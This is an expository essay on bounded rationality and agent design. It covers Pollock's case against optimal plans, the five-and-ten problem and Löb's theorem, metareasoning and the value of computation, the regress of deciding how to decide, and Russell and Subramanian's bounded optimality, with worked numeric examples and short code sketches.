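The *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, an older conjecture from 1990, is still plausible. It says that satisfiability for formulas of length L can't be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many earlier lower bounds still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. For the travelling salesman problem with n stops on a flat map, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly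 than √n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents of n^(0.5−ε).

The undecidability of planning without a step limit doesn't depend on any of these conjectures. Planning with partial observation is intractable unless P = PSPACE, which nobody has shown. Camara's result for symmetric preferences needs only P ≠ NP. But his proof that all tractable preferences are Hadwiger separable assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for programs with precomputed hints. An algorithm that works without hints refutes that version too, so the proof no longer supports its conclusion. Someone might still prove that conclusion or a slightly weaker one from a hypothesis that survives.

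### Pollock's case against optimal plans

The optimal plan can still be the target under these results, even where no program can find it quickly. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that it is the wrong target for an agent such as a planetary rover, which has to act in a largely unknown environment.

Pollock begins with a truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver but is built to carry one ton. Suppose delivering each load is worth 100, each trip costs 10, and carrying both loads at once does 50 worth of damage on average. One trip with both loads is worth 200 − 10 − 50 = 140, and a trip with only one load is worth 90. An agent that picks the best single action therefore takes both loads at once, although two separate trips would be worth 180. Pollock concludes that agents should evaluate plans rather than single actions.

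Another problem with comparing plans by expected value is that no plan of limited scope is optimal, since one can nearly always add another useful step. A rule that allows only optimal plans would therefore rule out all of them. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to office 1, which is worth 10, or to office 2, which is worth 8. The plan "go to office 2, then recharge the battery" may be worth 13, so it beats "go to office 1". But "go to office 1, then recharge the battery" is worth 15, and some longer plan will beat that.

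Any plan can be extended unless it is a *universal plan*, which specifies what to do in every possible situation for the rest of the agent's existence. Pollock argues that no real agent could construct one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than his figure of 10⁷⁸ for the number of elementary particles in the universe.

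He proposes that the agent keep a *master plan* M, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It should make a change C to the master plan if this raises the plan's expected value:

EV(M with the change C) > EV(M)

The agent keeps looking for such changes, and when it has to act, it follows the best master plan it has. Unlike a satisficer, it accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing and replaces that plan when it finds a better one.

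The argument about extending plans shows that we shouldn't compare plans of different scope, but it doesn't show that optimality makes no sense. If both delivery plans include recharging, or neither does, the plan for office 1 is better by 2. Pollock's own rule makes this kind of comparison, because it holds the rest of the master plan fixed. Given a master plan and a finite list of changes, there is always a best change. He is right that there may be no best plan if the agent can keep thinking of better ones forever.

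The argument from the number of situations is weaker still. It shows that no agent could store a universal plan as a table, but a short program can specify an action for every situation. One of Pollock's own examples illustrates this. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. On average, half the blocks are greasy. The arm removes a greasy block only 10% of the time and always removes the others. Each block removed earns $100, each push costs $2, and looking at the table to see which blocks are left costs $1. The agent has 300 chances to push. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states, and none of the planning programs that Pollock had surveyed could solve the problem, though people solve it easily. The best plan is to push every button once without looking, for an expected total of $15,900. A first push earns 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average. A block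 that is still there after a push must be greasy, so pushing its button again earns at most $8 on average.

Pollock would call this a toy problem, and he accepts that optimal plans make sense in toy problems. He also allows that general rules might cover large classes of situations, but finds it preposterous that they could cover everything a rover might meet. He is probably right about the rover, but his claim is about how irregular the rover's world is, and the number 2³⁰⁰ is not evidence for it.

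Searching for the optimum can also help an agent that never finds it. The researchers working on the Swedish tour could bound its error because they had been trying to prove that no shorter tour existed. An agent that only records improvements has no such bound and can't tell whether further search is worthwhile. Eurasia Review recommends that planning systems report the remaining gap along with the plan.

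Pollock's rule also leaves open which changes the agent considers. Suppose the truck's master plan is to carry both loads at once, which has a value of 140. Replacing this with a trip for the gold alone lowers the value to 90, and adding such a trip lowers it to 130. A program that tries one addition, deletion or replacement at a time will stop at 140. To reach 180, it has to delete one plan and add two in a single change. Pollock notes that some changes have to be made together, but the more combinations the program tries, the closer it comes to planning everything from scratch.

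To keep this manageable, Pollock has the agent assume that the value of two combined plans is the sum of their separate values unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. This is close to the condition that Camara derived for symmetric preferences, except that Camara's chooser needs the sum to be exact. Pollock says it remains to be seen whether a program can find exceptions to this default efficiently.

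### The five-and-ten problem

Pollock's agent needs to know the expected value of each plan. An agent that knows only its own code and the code of its environment has to work these values out, for example by searching for proofs about what follows from each action. *Controlling Constant Programs* describes such an agent for Newcomb's problem. The agent one-boxes if it finds a proof that one-boxing implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and two-boxing implies $1,000.

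In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The agent will take only one of the actions, so its statement about the other is true whatever payoff it mentions. The *five-and-ten problem* shows how this can go wrong. An agent has to choose between $5 and $10:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    return 5

ten_is_worse  = "if agent()==5 then world()==5, and if agent()==10 then world()==0"
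ten_is_better = "if agent()==5 then world()==5, and if agent()==10 then world()==10"

def agent():
    if provable(ten_is_worse, N):
        return 5
    if provable(ten_is_better, N):
        return 10
    return 5
```

The function `provable` checks every proof of up to N steps in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic. A general agent would try many pairs of payoffs, and this one happens to try the wrong pair first. That looks harmless, because anyone who reads `world` can see that taking 10 pays 10. But if N is large enough, the agent takes the $5. The argument starts by supposing that `ten_is_worse` has a proof of at most N steps:

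1. The agent finds the proof in its first search and returns 5.
2. `world()` therefore returns 5, so the first half of `ten_is_worse` is true.
3. `agent()` does not return 10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
4. `ten_is_worse` is therefore true.

This shows only that *if* `ten_is_worse` is provable, it is true. It is provable by *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem states that if a theory can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

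The proof uses a self-referential sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. The theory can then prove "if L is provable, then S". It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof, so it can prove S. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable". By assumption, it also proves "if S is provable, then S". Together, these give "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L. The theory has therefore proved L, so it can prove that L is provable, and S follows.

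Steps 1 to 4 are simple enough for the theory to carry out, so Löb's theorem applies to `ten_is_worse`. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that `ten_is_worse` has a proof within N steps if N is large enough. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. The proved claim that taking the $10 leads to a payoff of 0 is true, but only vacuously, because the agent never takes the $10.

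The agent does better with a smaller N. Proving `ten_is_better` takes only a few steps, because it follows directly from the code of `world`. If N is large enough for this proof but too small for the proof of `ten_is_worse`, the first search fails, the second succeeds and the agent takes the $10. If the agent instead searches for a proof of `ten_is_better` first, it takes the $10 for any N that allows the short proof. Step 1 of the argument then fails, because the agent would no longer return 5 even if `ten_is_worse` were provable.

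### Repairs and their assumptions

A programmer who already knows the right answer can order the searches correctly, but has little need for the agent. Trying shorter proofs first works here, but it relies on the sensible proof being shorter than the one that uses Löb's theorem. That may not be true if the agent first has to prove something difficult about its environment.

Another repair is to have the agent collect every payoff it can prove within N steps and take the action with the highest one. Suppose it could prove that taking 10 leads to 0. Since it can also prove that taking 10 leads to 10, it could combine the two proofs to show that it won't take 10. From that it could prove that taking 10 leads to a payoff of a billion, because anything follows from a false condition. It would then take 10, which contradicts what it had proved, so a sound theory can't contain such a proof. A comment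 on *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that the agent needs enough steps left to extend the proof, so the argument doesn't exclude misleading proofs whose length is very close to N.

The *chicken rule*, which also comes up in the comments, deals with this more directly. Before anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately:

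```
    for act in [5, 10]:
        if provable("agent() != " + str(act), N + extra):
            return act
```

If `ten_is_worse` were provable in N steps, a slightly longer proof would show that the agent doesn't take 10. The chicken rule would then make it take 10, so step 1 fails again. This argument assumes that `extra` covers the additional steps and that the theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the agent would take whichever action came first in the list. The agent can't check consistency from within its theory, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

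One commenter asks why the agent doesn't run the environment once for each action, substituting that action for the call to `agent()`. This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, but it fails in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem because the substitution doesn't affect the separate predictor.

### When more computing power lowers the payoff

The five-and-ten agent lost money when N increased because it ran its searches in a bad order. In a version of Newcomb's problem called *agent simulates predictor*, an agent can lose money by correctly working out what the predictor has done.

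The predictor has time for M steps. If the agent's program finishes within M steps, the predictor runs it and sees the choice. Otherwise, it looks for a short proof that the agent will one-box, and leaves box B empty if it finds none.

An agent that runs in far fewer than M steps can't work through everything the predictor does, but it can prove that the predictor will run it and correctly predict its choice. It therefore proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it one-boxes.

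If the agent instead has far more than M steps, it can run the predictor from start to finish and learn whether box B is full. Either way, it can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. Since this agent won't one-box, the predictor can't prove that it will. Box B is therefore empty, and the more powerful agent gets $1,000.

A powerful agent can still win. If its program does a long calculation and then one-boxes regardless of the result, the predictor can prove from the program's last line alone that it will one-box, and fill the box. So someone who ranks policies would install a program that ignores what it could learn about the predictor. A causal decision theorist would object, as in the original problem.

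The agent could also limit its own search to fewer than M steps. For this to work, it has to recognise early that a predictor is involved and know roughly how large M is. The limit also has to be part of the program that the predictor examines, because box B is already full or empty by the time the agent runs.

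## Deciding when the agent stops computing

In *agent simulates predictor*, limiting the search helped because the predictor could examine the agent's program. Usually the reason for a limit is simply that computing takes time and money, and at some point the next step is not likely to add enough to justify them. *Metareasoning* is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop. It requires a way to value a computation before performing it.

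### What a computation is worth

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, uses an example much like his later one about the digit of √2. Option A pays $100. Option B pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime, and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number but hasn't tested whether it is prime. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent thinks the number has a 0.4 probability of being prime, and that a test costs $10.

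An agent that chooses now takes B, which is worth 0.6 × 200 = 120. An agent that tests first will take A if the number is prime and B if it isn't, so it expects

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = 160.

The test improves the choice by 40 and costs 10, so it is worth doing.

The test improves the outcome only in the 40% of cases where its result changes the agent's choice and saves it $100. If B paid $110 for a prime number, the agent would choose B regardless of the result, so the test would be worth nothing no matter how unsure the agent was.

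The value of the test also depends on what the agent believes beforehand. Only about one in 1,150 numbers of this length is prime. An agent that knew this, and thought someone had picked the number at random, would expect the test to add about 9 cents, so it would take B without testing.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the general definition in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents it, the *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. An agent that follows this definition runs a loop:

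```
def decide(beliefs):
    while True:
        c = most_valuable_computation(beliefs)
        if value(c, beliefs) <= 0:
            return best_act(beliefs)
        beliefs = update(beliefs, run(c))
```

The statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way in 1968. He later used the term *type II rationality* for agents that optimally decide what to compute before they act. A type II agent may choose the wrong option if finding the right one would have taken more computation than the expected gain justified.

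### Looking one step ahead

"Continuing optimally" is the difficult part of the definition, because the value of one computation depends on all those that might follow. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by assuming that the agent will perform at most one more computation. They used this one-step estimate to control search in the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

The estimate tends to stop the agent too early. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that shows why, and the version here adds prices. A program must choose between two moves in a game that pays $900 for a win. The first move wins half the time, so it is worth $450. The second move's chance of winning is either one third or two thirds, and the two are equally likely, so it is also worth $450 at the start. For $5, the program can simulate one game that begins with the second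 move.

A simulated win raises the value of the second move to $500, and a loss lowers it to $400, so after a loss the program would play the first move instead. One simulation therefore raises the expected payoff from $450 to $475, and this $25 gain is well above the simulation's cost.

If the simulation is a win, another win would raise the second move's estimated value to $540, and a loss would lower it to $450, equal to the first move's. Neither result would give the program a reason to switch, so one more simulation has no value by itself, and the program stops under the one-step rule. But two losses in a row would lower the second move's value to $400, and switching to the first move would then gain $50. The chance of this is 2/9, so the option to run two more simulations is worth about $11. It costs only about $7 on average, because the program can skip the second simulation if the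 first is a win.

The best policy is to continue until simulated wins outnumber losses by two, or losses outnumber wins by two.

| Rule | Average number of simulations | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | 0 | $450 |
| One-step estimate | 1 | $470 |
| Always run three simulations | 3 | $471 |
| Stop at a lead of two | 3.6 | $477 |

Here a fixed number of simulations does slightly better than the one-step estimate, although it ignores the results until the end.

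Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule continues computing, the best policy does too, so a programmer can trust the rule when it favours more computing. The rule may stop too early, but stopping is optimal if the rule would stop now and in every situation the agent could reach from here.

### How long the best policy can run

On average, an agent should not spend more on deciding than the decision is worth. Knowing the second move's true win rate would raise the expected payoff to $525, so simulation can't add more than $75 on average. At $5 per simulation, the best policy can't average more than 15 simulations.

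In some runs, the program spends more on simulations than it could ever have gained. After two simulations, it has a 4/9 probability of being back at a tie, in the same position as at the start. About once in 660 decisions, it will run 16 simulations without reaching a lead of two. By then it has spent $80, more than the $75 it could have gained. It should still continue, because the money is gone either way and further simulation is worth $27 on average after costs, as it was at the start.

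If the agent instead believed that every win rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely for the second move, the best policy would run at most 42 simulations, according to a bound that Hay and colleagues proved. Each new result would change the estimated win rate less than the one before, until no single result could change it enough to justify running another simulation.

### Choosing what to compute

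When there are several options, the agent also has to decide which one to examine. Hay and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process whose states are the results of the computations so far. Its actions are to run one of the available computations or to stop and take the option that looks best.

Earlier researchers used rules from bandit problems to choose which moves a program should simulate. In a bandit problem, trying a poor arm means giving up real rewards. Simulating a poor move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and it is useful if it might show that the move is better than it looked. Bandit rules therefore make a program simulate moves with low estimates too rarely. They also don't specify when to stop, because their designers assumed an endless series of trials.

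Another difference is that the best computation depends on the other options available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, with payoffs multiplied by 100, option 1 is equally likely to yield 150 or −150, and option 2 is equally likely to yield 175 or 25. The agent can check what either option will yield, but each check subtracts 20 from its payoff. Without checking, it would take option 2, which yields 100 on average. Checking option 1 raises the expected payoff to 125, or 105 after subtracting the 20. Checking option 2 adds nothing, because the agent would take it even if it yielded only 25, which is still more than option 1's average of 0.

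If the agent also has a third option that is certain to pay 100, checking option 1 still adds 25, but checking option 2 now adds 37.5, because the agent can take the third option if option 2 turns out to pay 25. So no rule that scores each option by itself, as the best-known solution to bandit problems does, can always pick the right computation.

An exact solution often takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues propose a *blinkered* policy. For each option, it calculates the value of any number of further computations about that option alone, and then picks the most valuable. In tests with 25 options and a range of penalties for computing, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule and the bandit rules. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so lowering the penalty hardly improved its results.

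They also tested a related method in 9 × 9 Go. They modified Pachi, a strong program, to use an upper bound on the value of each simulation when choosing among its immediate moves. The program stopped simulating and moved when all these bounds fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. It won up to 64% of games against the version with the standard bandit method when allowed 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller with much lower allowances, because stopping early led to poor moves, and with much higher ones, because the saved simulations added little later.

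With 1,000 games in each test, chance can't explain a figure of 64%. But it is the best result from several thresholds tried against the same opponent, so it probably overstates the advantage a little. The modified program had a different way of choosing simulations as well as a different stopping rule, so the figure doesn't show how much stopping alone contributed.

The theory makes several assumptions that a programmer has to check. It subtracts the same amount of utility for every computation and treats the probabilities of the results as known. The blinkered policy also requires each computation to be about only one option. The method worked in the Go program even though the deeper search improves as it runs, which means later simulations of a move don't have the same win rate as earlier ones.

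The theory also leaves out the time its own calculations take. For a choice between a known and an unknown option, like the one above with all win rates equally likely, the time needed to find the best policy grows with the square of the ratio of the prize to the cost of a simulation. Dividing that cost by ten makes the calculation about a hundred times longer. Finding the best policy is worthwhile when each simulation is an expensive engineering run, but it may be a waste when a simulation takes a millisecond.

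### The regress

The loop in `decide` has the same gap, because it counts the computation used by `run(c)` but not the computation used to work out `value(c, beliefs)`. If working out that value takes a lot of computation, the agent should first decide whether to do it. That decision also takes computation, as does deciding whether to make it, and there is no obvious place to stop.

Many economists explain imperfect choices by assuming that finding the best action takes time and effort, so people use the procedure that is best once that time and effort are counted. This seemed inconsistent, because finding the best procedure should be at least as hard as finding the best action.

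An infinite regress is not a problem if the answers stop changing at some level. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action can't always require intelligent planning beforehand, since the planning would need planning of its own. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that game theorists regularly assume, without any absurdity, that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever.

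### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman builds a series of models of the agent with the 500-digit number. In the first, the agent chooses between A and B. It is unsure what B pays, so the second model adds ways of finding out, such as testing the number. But the agent may not know how long a test takes or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits, so the third model adds ways of learning that, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each addition brings new uncertainty, which Lipman represents with impossible worlds, and the next model adds options for resolving it.

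The series ends if it reaches a *fixed point*, where the options include every available way of reducing the agent's uncertainty, and the description of that uncertainty covers every option. Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on don't reach one in general. For example, a procedure could start with a computation about level 1, then do one about level 2, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, because it uses every level, but it becomes available once the model contains them all.

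Lipman therefore continues into the *transfinite ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. A further level follows all the finite ones, and another follows that. He proves that, far enough out, every procedure the agent could follow has already appeared at an earlier level. Roughly, this is because any one procedure can draw on only so many levels.

The proof requires a limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels a single computation can draw on. Without it, the agent could test whether the true state belonged to any given set of states. There are always more sets of states than states, so no description of the uncertainty could cover all the options. The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible outputs and draws on at most a fixed, finite number of levels, and if the number of steps is bounded.

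The economist, not the agent, goes through these levels to find a complete description of the agent's options and of how the agent sees them. Lipman then assumes that the agent chooses the option it perceives as best, because otherwise its behaviour would have no explanation. He concludes that an economist can assume an "optimal" procedure without contradiction, though the agent's perceptions may still be badly wrong.

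This result removes an objection to a kind of economic model, but it is little help in writing an agent. The proof shows that a suitable description exists but not how to construct it, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given. For the 500-digit number, these include the 0.4 and the $10, which a programmer has to supply. Some uncertainty also remains at the fixed point, because no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

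### A regress that doesn't settle

Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser reached a different conclusion in 1988, and Mongin presents a simple version of their model. A firm chooses its output according to the wage it has to pay. Its first rule is to produce the best output for each wage, say 500 units at a wage of 10 and 300 at a wage of 20.

The firm also pays programmers to work out its output, so it should take their cost into account. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it includes more distinct decisions. The rule "always produce 500" costs less than the first rule and gives the same output when the wage is 10. The rule "always produce 300" also costs less and gives the same output when the wage is 20. At the second level, the firm therefore replaces its first rule with a rule for picking one of these two. But that second-level rule also includes two distinct decisions, so the firm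 replaces it at a third level for the same reason, and so on. Under this assumption, the regress settles only if the best output is the same at every wage.

Mongin concludes that optimising can be irrational, because an optimiser who applies the principle to its own optimising would reject what it had just done. He calls this an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and notes that the result could change completely if the wage didn't affect costs at every level.

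The model is less troubling than it first appears. The rule "always produce 500" takes little computation only because someone has already worked out that 500 is the right output when the wage is 10. Each level omits the work of finding its rule, which is counted only at the next level. If all constant rules require the same amount of computation, the firm also produces the same output at every level, and only the description of its rule changes. The model does show that a procedure can look optimal merely because the calculation used to select it was not counted.

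Mongin and Walliser's result doesn't contradict Lipman's, because the two address different problems. Lipman asks whether an economist can list all the agent's options and uncertainty. Mongin and Walliser ask whether the best rule at one level remains the best once the computation it requires is taken into account at the next level.

One could reply to Mongin that real people think about only a few levels. He answers that an economist who says people optimise must either define the costs at higher levels or admit that people may not be optimising. One could also reply that every decision rule has a regress. Mongin agrees, but points out that some of these regresses settle at once. For example, a firm could optimise up to some level n and keep the result at all higher levels. He admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient, but a programmer can write it.

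### When stopping is reasonable

Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, starts from the fact that people do stop deliberating and asks what makes it rational to stop at some finite level. Roughly, Lin's answer is that an agent may act once thinking further about how to decide is no longer obviously better than one of the available acts. With the 500-digit number, testing is obviously better than guessing, since it is worth 150 after costs and guessing is worth 120. Looking for a cheaper test might save up to $10 or waste an afternoon, so the agent may reasonably run the test it has. This rule is almost specific enough to program, but the programmer still has to define "obviously".

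The social theorist Jon Elster proposed satisficing as a way to stop the regress. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects that a satisficer has to choose a standard, an order in which to look at options and a way of adjusting the standard. The agent could deliberate about each of these, so the regress continues.

Thorstad's own proposal begins with a traveller booking a hotel for a conference. She decides to take the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent room at $100 with a good rewards programme because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her method seems sensible, but she would probably change the booking if someone showed her the two rooms side by side.

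On Simon's account of procedural rationality, the booking would be rational because it came from a sensible method. Thorstad argues that we should instead judge the booking and the method each by its own standard, which he calls *level separation*. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and a method is rational if no other method has a higher expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of using it. If the rejected room was worth $60 more to the traveller, but comparing every room on every feature would have taken time worth $100, then her method was rational even though her booking was not.

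Thorstad supports this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. They tend to take longer and feel less sure than they do on a version with no tempting wrong answer, so they seem to notice the risk of error. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, and a sensible policy for when to check will let some mistakes through. Thorstad therefore calls the policy rational and the answer irrational. On Simon's account, extended to this case, either both are rational or neither is.

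Under level separation, the regress becomes a series of separate problems, each of which can have its own solution. An agent faces only the levels at which it can act, probably the first few. At a much higher level, such as the twelfth, the right choice may be not to deliberate.

This helps reviewers understand how a program can make a bad choice without a fault in its design, but it doesn't determine when the program should stop. The traveller could only have discovered that her booking was wrong by making the comparison that wasn't worth making. Applying Thorstad's standard for methods also takes work, because someone has to compare the methods by their expected utility.

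### A stopping rule that a programmer can use

The programmer can do that work in advance. In the game with two moves, the best policy reduces to a few lines:

```
def choose_move(max_simulations):
    lead = 0
    for _ in range(max_simulations):
        lead = lead + simulate_second_move()   # +1 for a win, -1 for a loss
        if abs(lead) == 2:
            break
    return "second" if lead > 0 else "first"
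```

The running program compares a count with two and doesn't estimate the value of anything. This comparison takes almost no computation, so there is no further level to consider. A limit of 20 simulations would protect against a mistake in the reasoning behind the rule, and it would cut short only about one decision in 3,300.

The programmer now faces the same problem as the agent, having to decide how long to look for a good rule. The best policy earns about $6 more per decision than always running three simulations. Finding it is worth about $6,000 if the program will make 1,000 decisions, but if the program will make only one, the programmer should settle for three simulations. The programmer won't know the $6 in advance, but can easily calculate an upper bound. Three simulations earn $471, and perfect knowledge of the win rate would earn $525, so further thought can add at most $54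 per decision. When a bound like this falls below the cost of another round of thinking, the programmer can stop without knowing what that round would have found.

This is a stricter version of Lin's answer, with the bound replacing the judgement about what is obvious. Of the four responses to the regress, Lin's comes closest to a usable rule. Mongin's routine of stopping at a fixed level can also be run, but it includes no method for choosing the level. Mongin's example of the firm does show that the programmer should compare rules by their results after deducting all resources used, including the time the program spends estimating what to compute. That amounts to optimising the whole program instead of each deliberation.

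If the programmer has no probabilities, trial runs can replace the calculation, as they did for the threshold in the Go program. Either way, the rule depends on the problems the programmer designed it for. Suppose the second move's win rate were either 49% or 51%, instead of a third or two thirds. Knowing which would be worth only $4.50, less than the price of one simulation, so the best program would choose at once, but `choose_move` would run about four simulations and spend $20.

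## Judging a program by the best its machine can do

The stopping rule in `choose_move` was the best one for a second move that wins either a third or two thirds of its games. It was the best among programs that had to pay $5 for each simulation, though a player who already knew the win rate could do better. Russell and Subramanian argue that we should judge every agent this way, and they contrast it with three older standards.

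A *perfectly rational* agent acts at every instant to maximise expected utility, given what it has observed. In chess, it would play the best move as soon as its turn came. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing which action to choose takes time.

A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the choice that was right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end meets this standard, but it loses because it runs out of time. AI researchers had mostly worked towards calculative rationality, hoping that shortcuts and approximations would then bring their programs close to perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian doubted that such designs were a good place to start, though they admitted that they couldn't prove it.

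A *metalevel rational* agent finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision. This is one interpretation of Good's type II rationality. At chess, the agent would examine whichever positions lead to the best move within the time limit. But working out which positions those are may be harder than choosing the move, and the standard doesn't count that work.

A program is *boundedly optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run performs better overall in the given environments. If the program spends time deciding what to compute, it acts later, and its score already reflects the delay. We therefore don't need to account separately for the regress of deciding how to decide. A boundedly optimal program may choose its computations badly in some situations, as long as no other program does better overall.

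For the formal definition, let M be the machine and L the finite set of programs it can run. An environment E has a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives. The designer gives each environment a probability p(E) and each complete history of states a utility U. The value of a program l is then

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that l produces on M in E), summed over the environments,

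and l is bounded-optimal if no program in L has a higher value. Perfect rationality maximises the same quantity over all agent functions, feasible or not. Because L is finite, at least one program always meets the bounded standard.

### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for a simple kind of machine. The machine has a stock of decision procedures, each with a running time and a *quality*, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

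Their example has three procedures, called quick, medium and slow here. Quick has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, medium has 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and slow has 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds.

Suppose the program runs all three in that order. Quick finishes after 2 seconds and medium after 7, but slow would need until 14. The deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program's value is

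0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A short function gives the value of any list. Each time a better procedure finishes, it adds the improvement in quality, multiplied by the probability that the deadline is still to come:

```
def value(procedures, prob_deadline_after):
    total, elapsed, best = 0, 0, 0
    for quality, runtime in procedures:
        elapsed = elapsed + runtime
        if quality > best:
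            total = total + (quality - best) * prob_deadline_after(elapsed)
            best = quality
    return total
```

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Slow gives the best recommendations, but on its own it scores only 0.21 because the deadline comes before it finishes 70% of the time.

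The tie at 0.25 occurs because quality is proportional to running time in this example. Running quick before medium gives the machine a recommendation of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds that medium takes, but it delays medium's 0.5 by 2 seconds. These effects cancel because 0.2 × 5 = 0.5 × 2. If quick had a quality of 0.3, running quick and then medium would score 0.30, more than any procedure by itself.

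The tie also requires the machine to receive a signal when the deadline arrives. Without one, the machine acts only at the end of its list. Medium still scores 0.25, but quick followed by medium scores 0.15, because the machine doesn't act until 7 seconds have passed. Russell and Subramanian leave this case aside. They compare it to deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk someone else publishing first.

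If the designer knows the deadline, a single procedure is always enough. The best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, so with a deadline of 8 seconds it runs the slow procedure and scores 0.7. A single procedure is also enough if there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the score by a fixed amount. The best program then runs the procedure with the highest score after that deduction. At 0.05 a second, the slow procedure scores 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, the medium one 0.25 and the quick one 0.10.

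These optimal programs can be brittle. Slow is the best choice for a deadline of 8 seconds but earns nothing if the deadline is 6. A designer who foresees this can include both deadlines among the environments. Medium scores 0.5 either way, so it becomes the best program once the probability of the 6-second deadline exceeds 2/7 (about 29%). Below that, slow is still bounded-optimal, even though it earns nothing whenever the deadline is 6 seconds. The designer could instead maximise the worst-case score, which favours medium, but would still have to anticipate the 6-second deadline.

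### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested their method on a simulated version of the mail sorter. The machine had 40 neural networks for reading addresses, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of addresses correctly, which is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. A letter in the right bin was worth 1 and a letter in the wrong bin 0. The machine could also reject a letter immediately. The deadline for each letter was the arrival of the next, which the machine could detect, so there were no jams.

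Forty networks can form 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, lists in order of quality. The designer doesn't need to try them all, because a method like the house seller's backward induction builds the best long lists out of the best shorter ones. With these running times, this method takes roughly 1.3 million steps.

The researchers compared the best list with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which chose a network that would finish before the next letter in 50% or 90% of cases. The best list and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the list was about 7% better on the same hardware. When letters came more slowly, the list gained by rejecting fewer of them, since a fast network had usually produced an answer before a slower one finished. The 90% rule did badly when the average gap between letters was three seconds or less. The 50% rule was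 about as good as the best single network when the average gap was two seconds or less, but far worse when it exceeded five seconds.

As the gaps became more variable around the same 20-second average, the list did better than the best single network, and its own performance hardly changed. So a program that prepares a rough answer first can be less brittle than one that commits to a single procedure.

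The 7% depends on an accuracy curve that the researchers assumed, and a curve with weaker diminishing returns would reduce the gain from using a list. The best list is optimal only among lists of these 40 networks. A program that examined the handwriting before choosing a suitable network might do better, but the machine in the model can't run it.

### The numbers the designer supplies

The designer of the mail sorter had to state how often letters arrive, how accurate each network is and how bad a misrouted letter is. Bounded optimality doesn't supply any of these. A program can be bounded-optimal for a utility function that ignores something the owner cares about, such as whether urgent letters arrive first.

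A program can learn some of the numbers. Russell and Subramanian considered a designer who learns one procedure for each running time from experience, and also estimates its quality. Suppose each procedure is within ε of the best possible one for its running time, and each estimate of quality is within η of the truth. The program built from them then has a value within

ε + 2η

of the optimum. If both errors are 0.01, the designer loses at most 0.03. Each error bound may fail with a small probability, and these probabilities add up. For a list of five procedures, if each bound fails 1% of the time, the designer can be at least 90% confident in the result.

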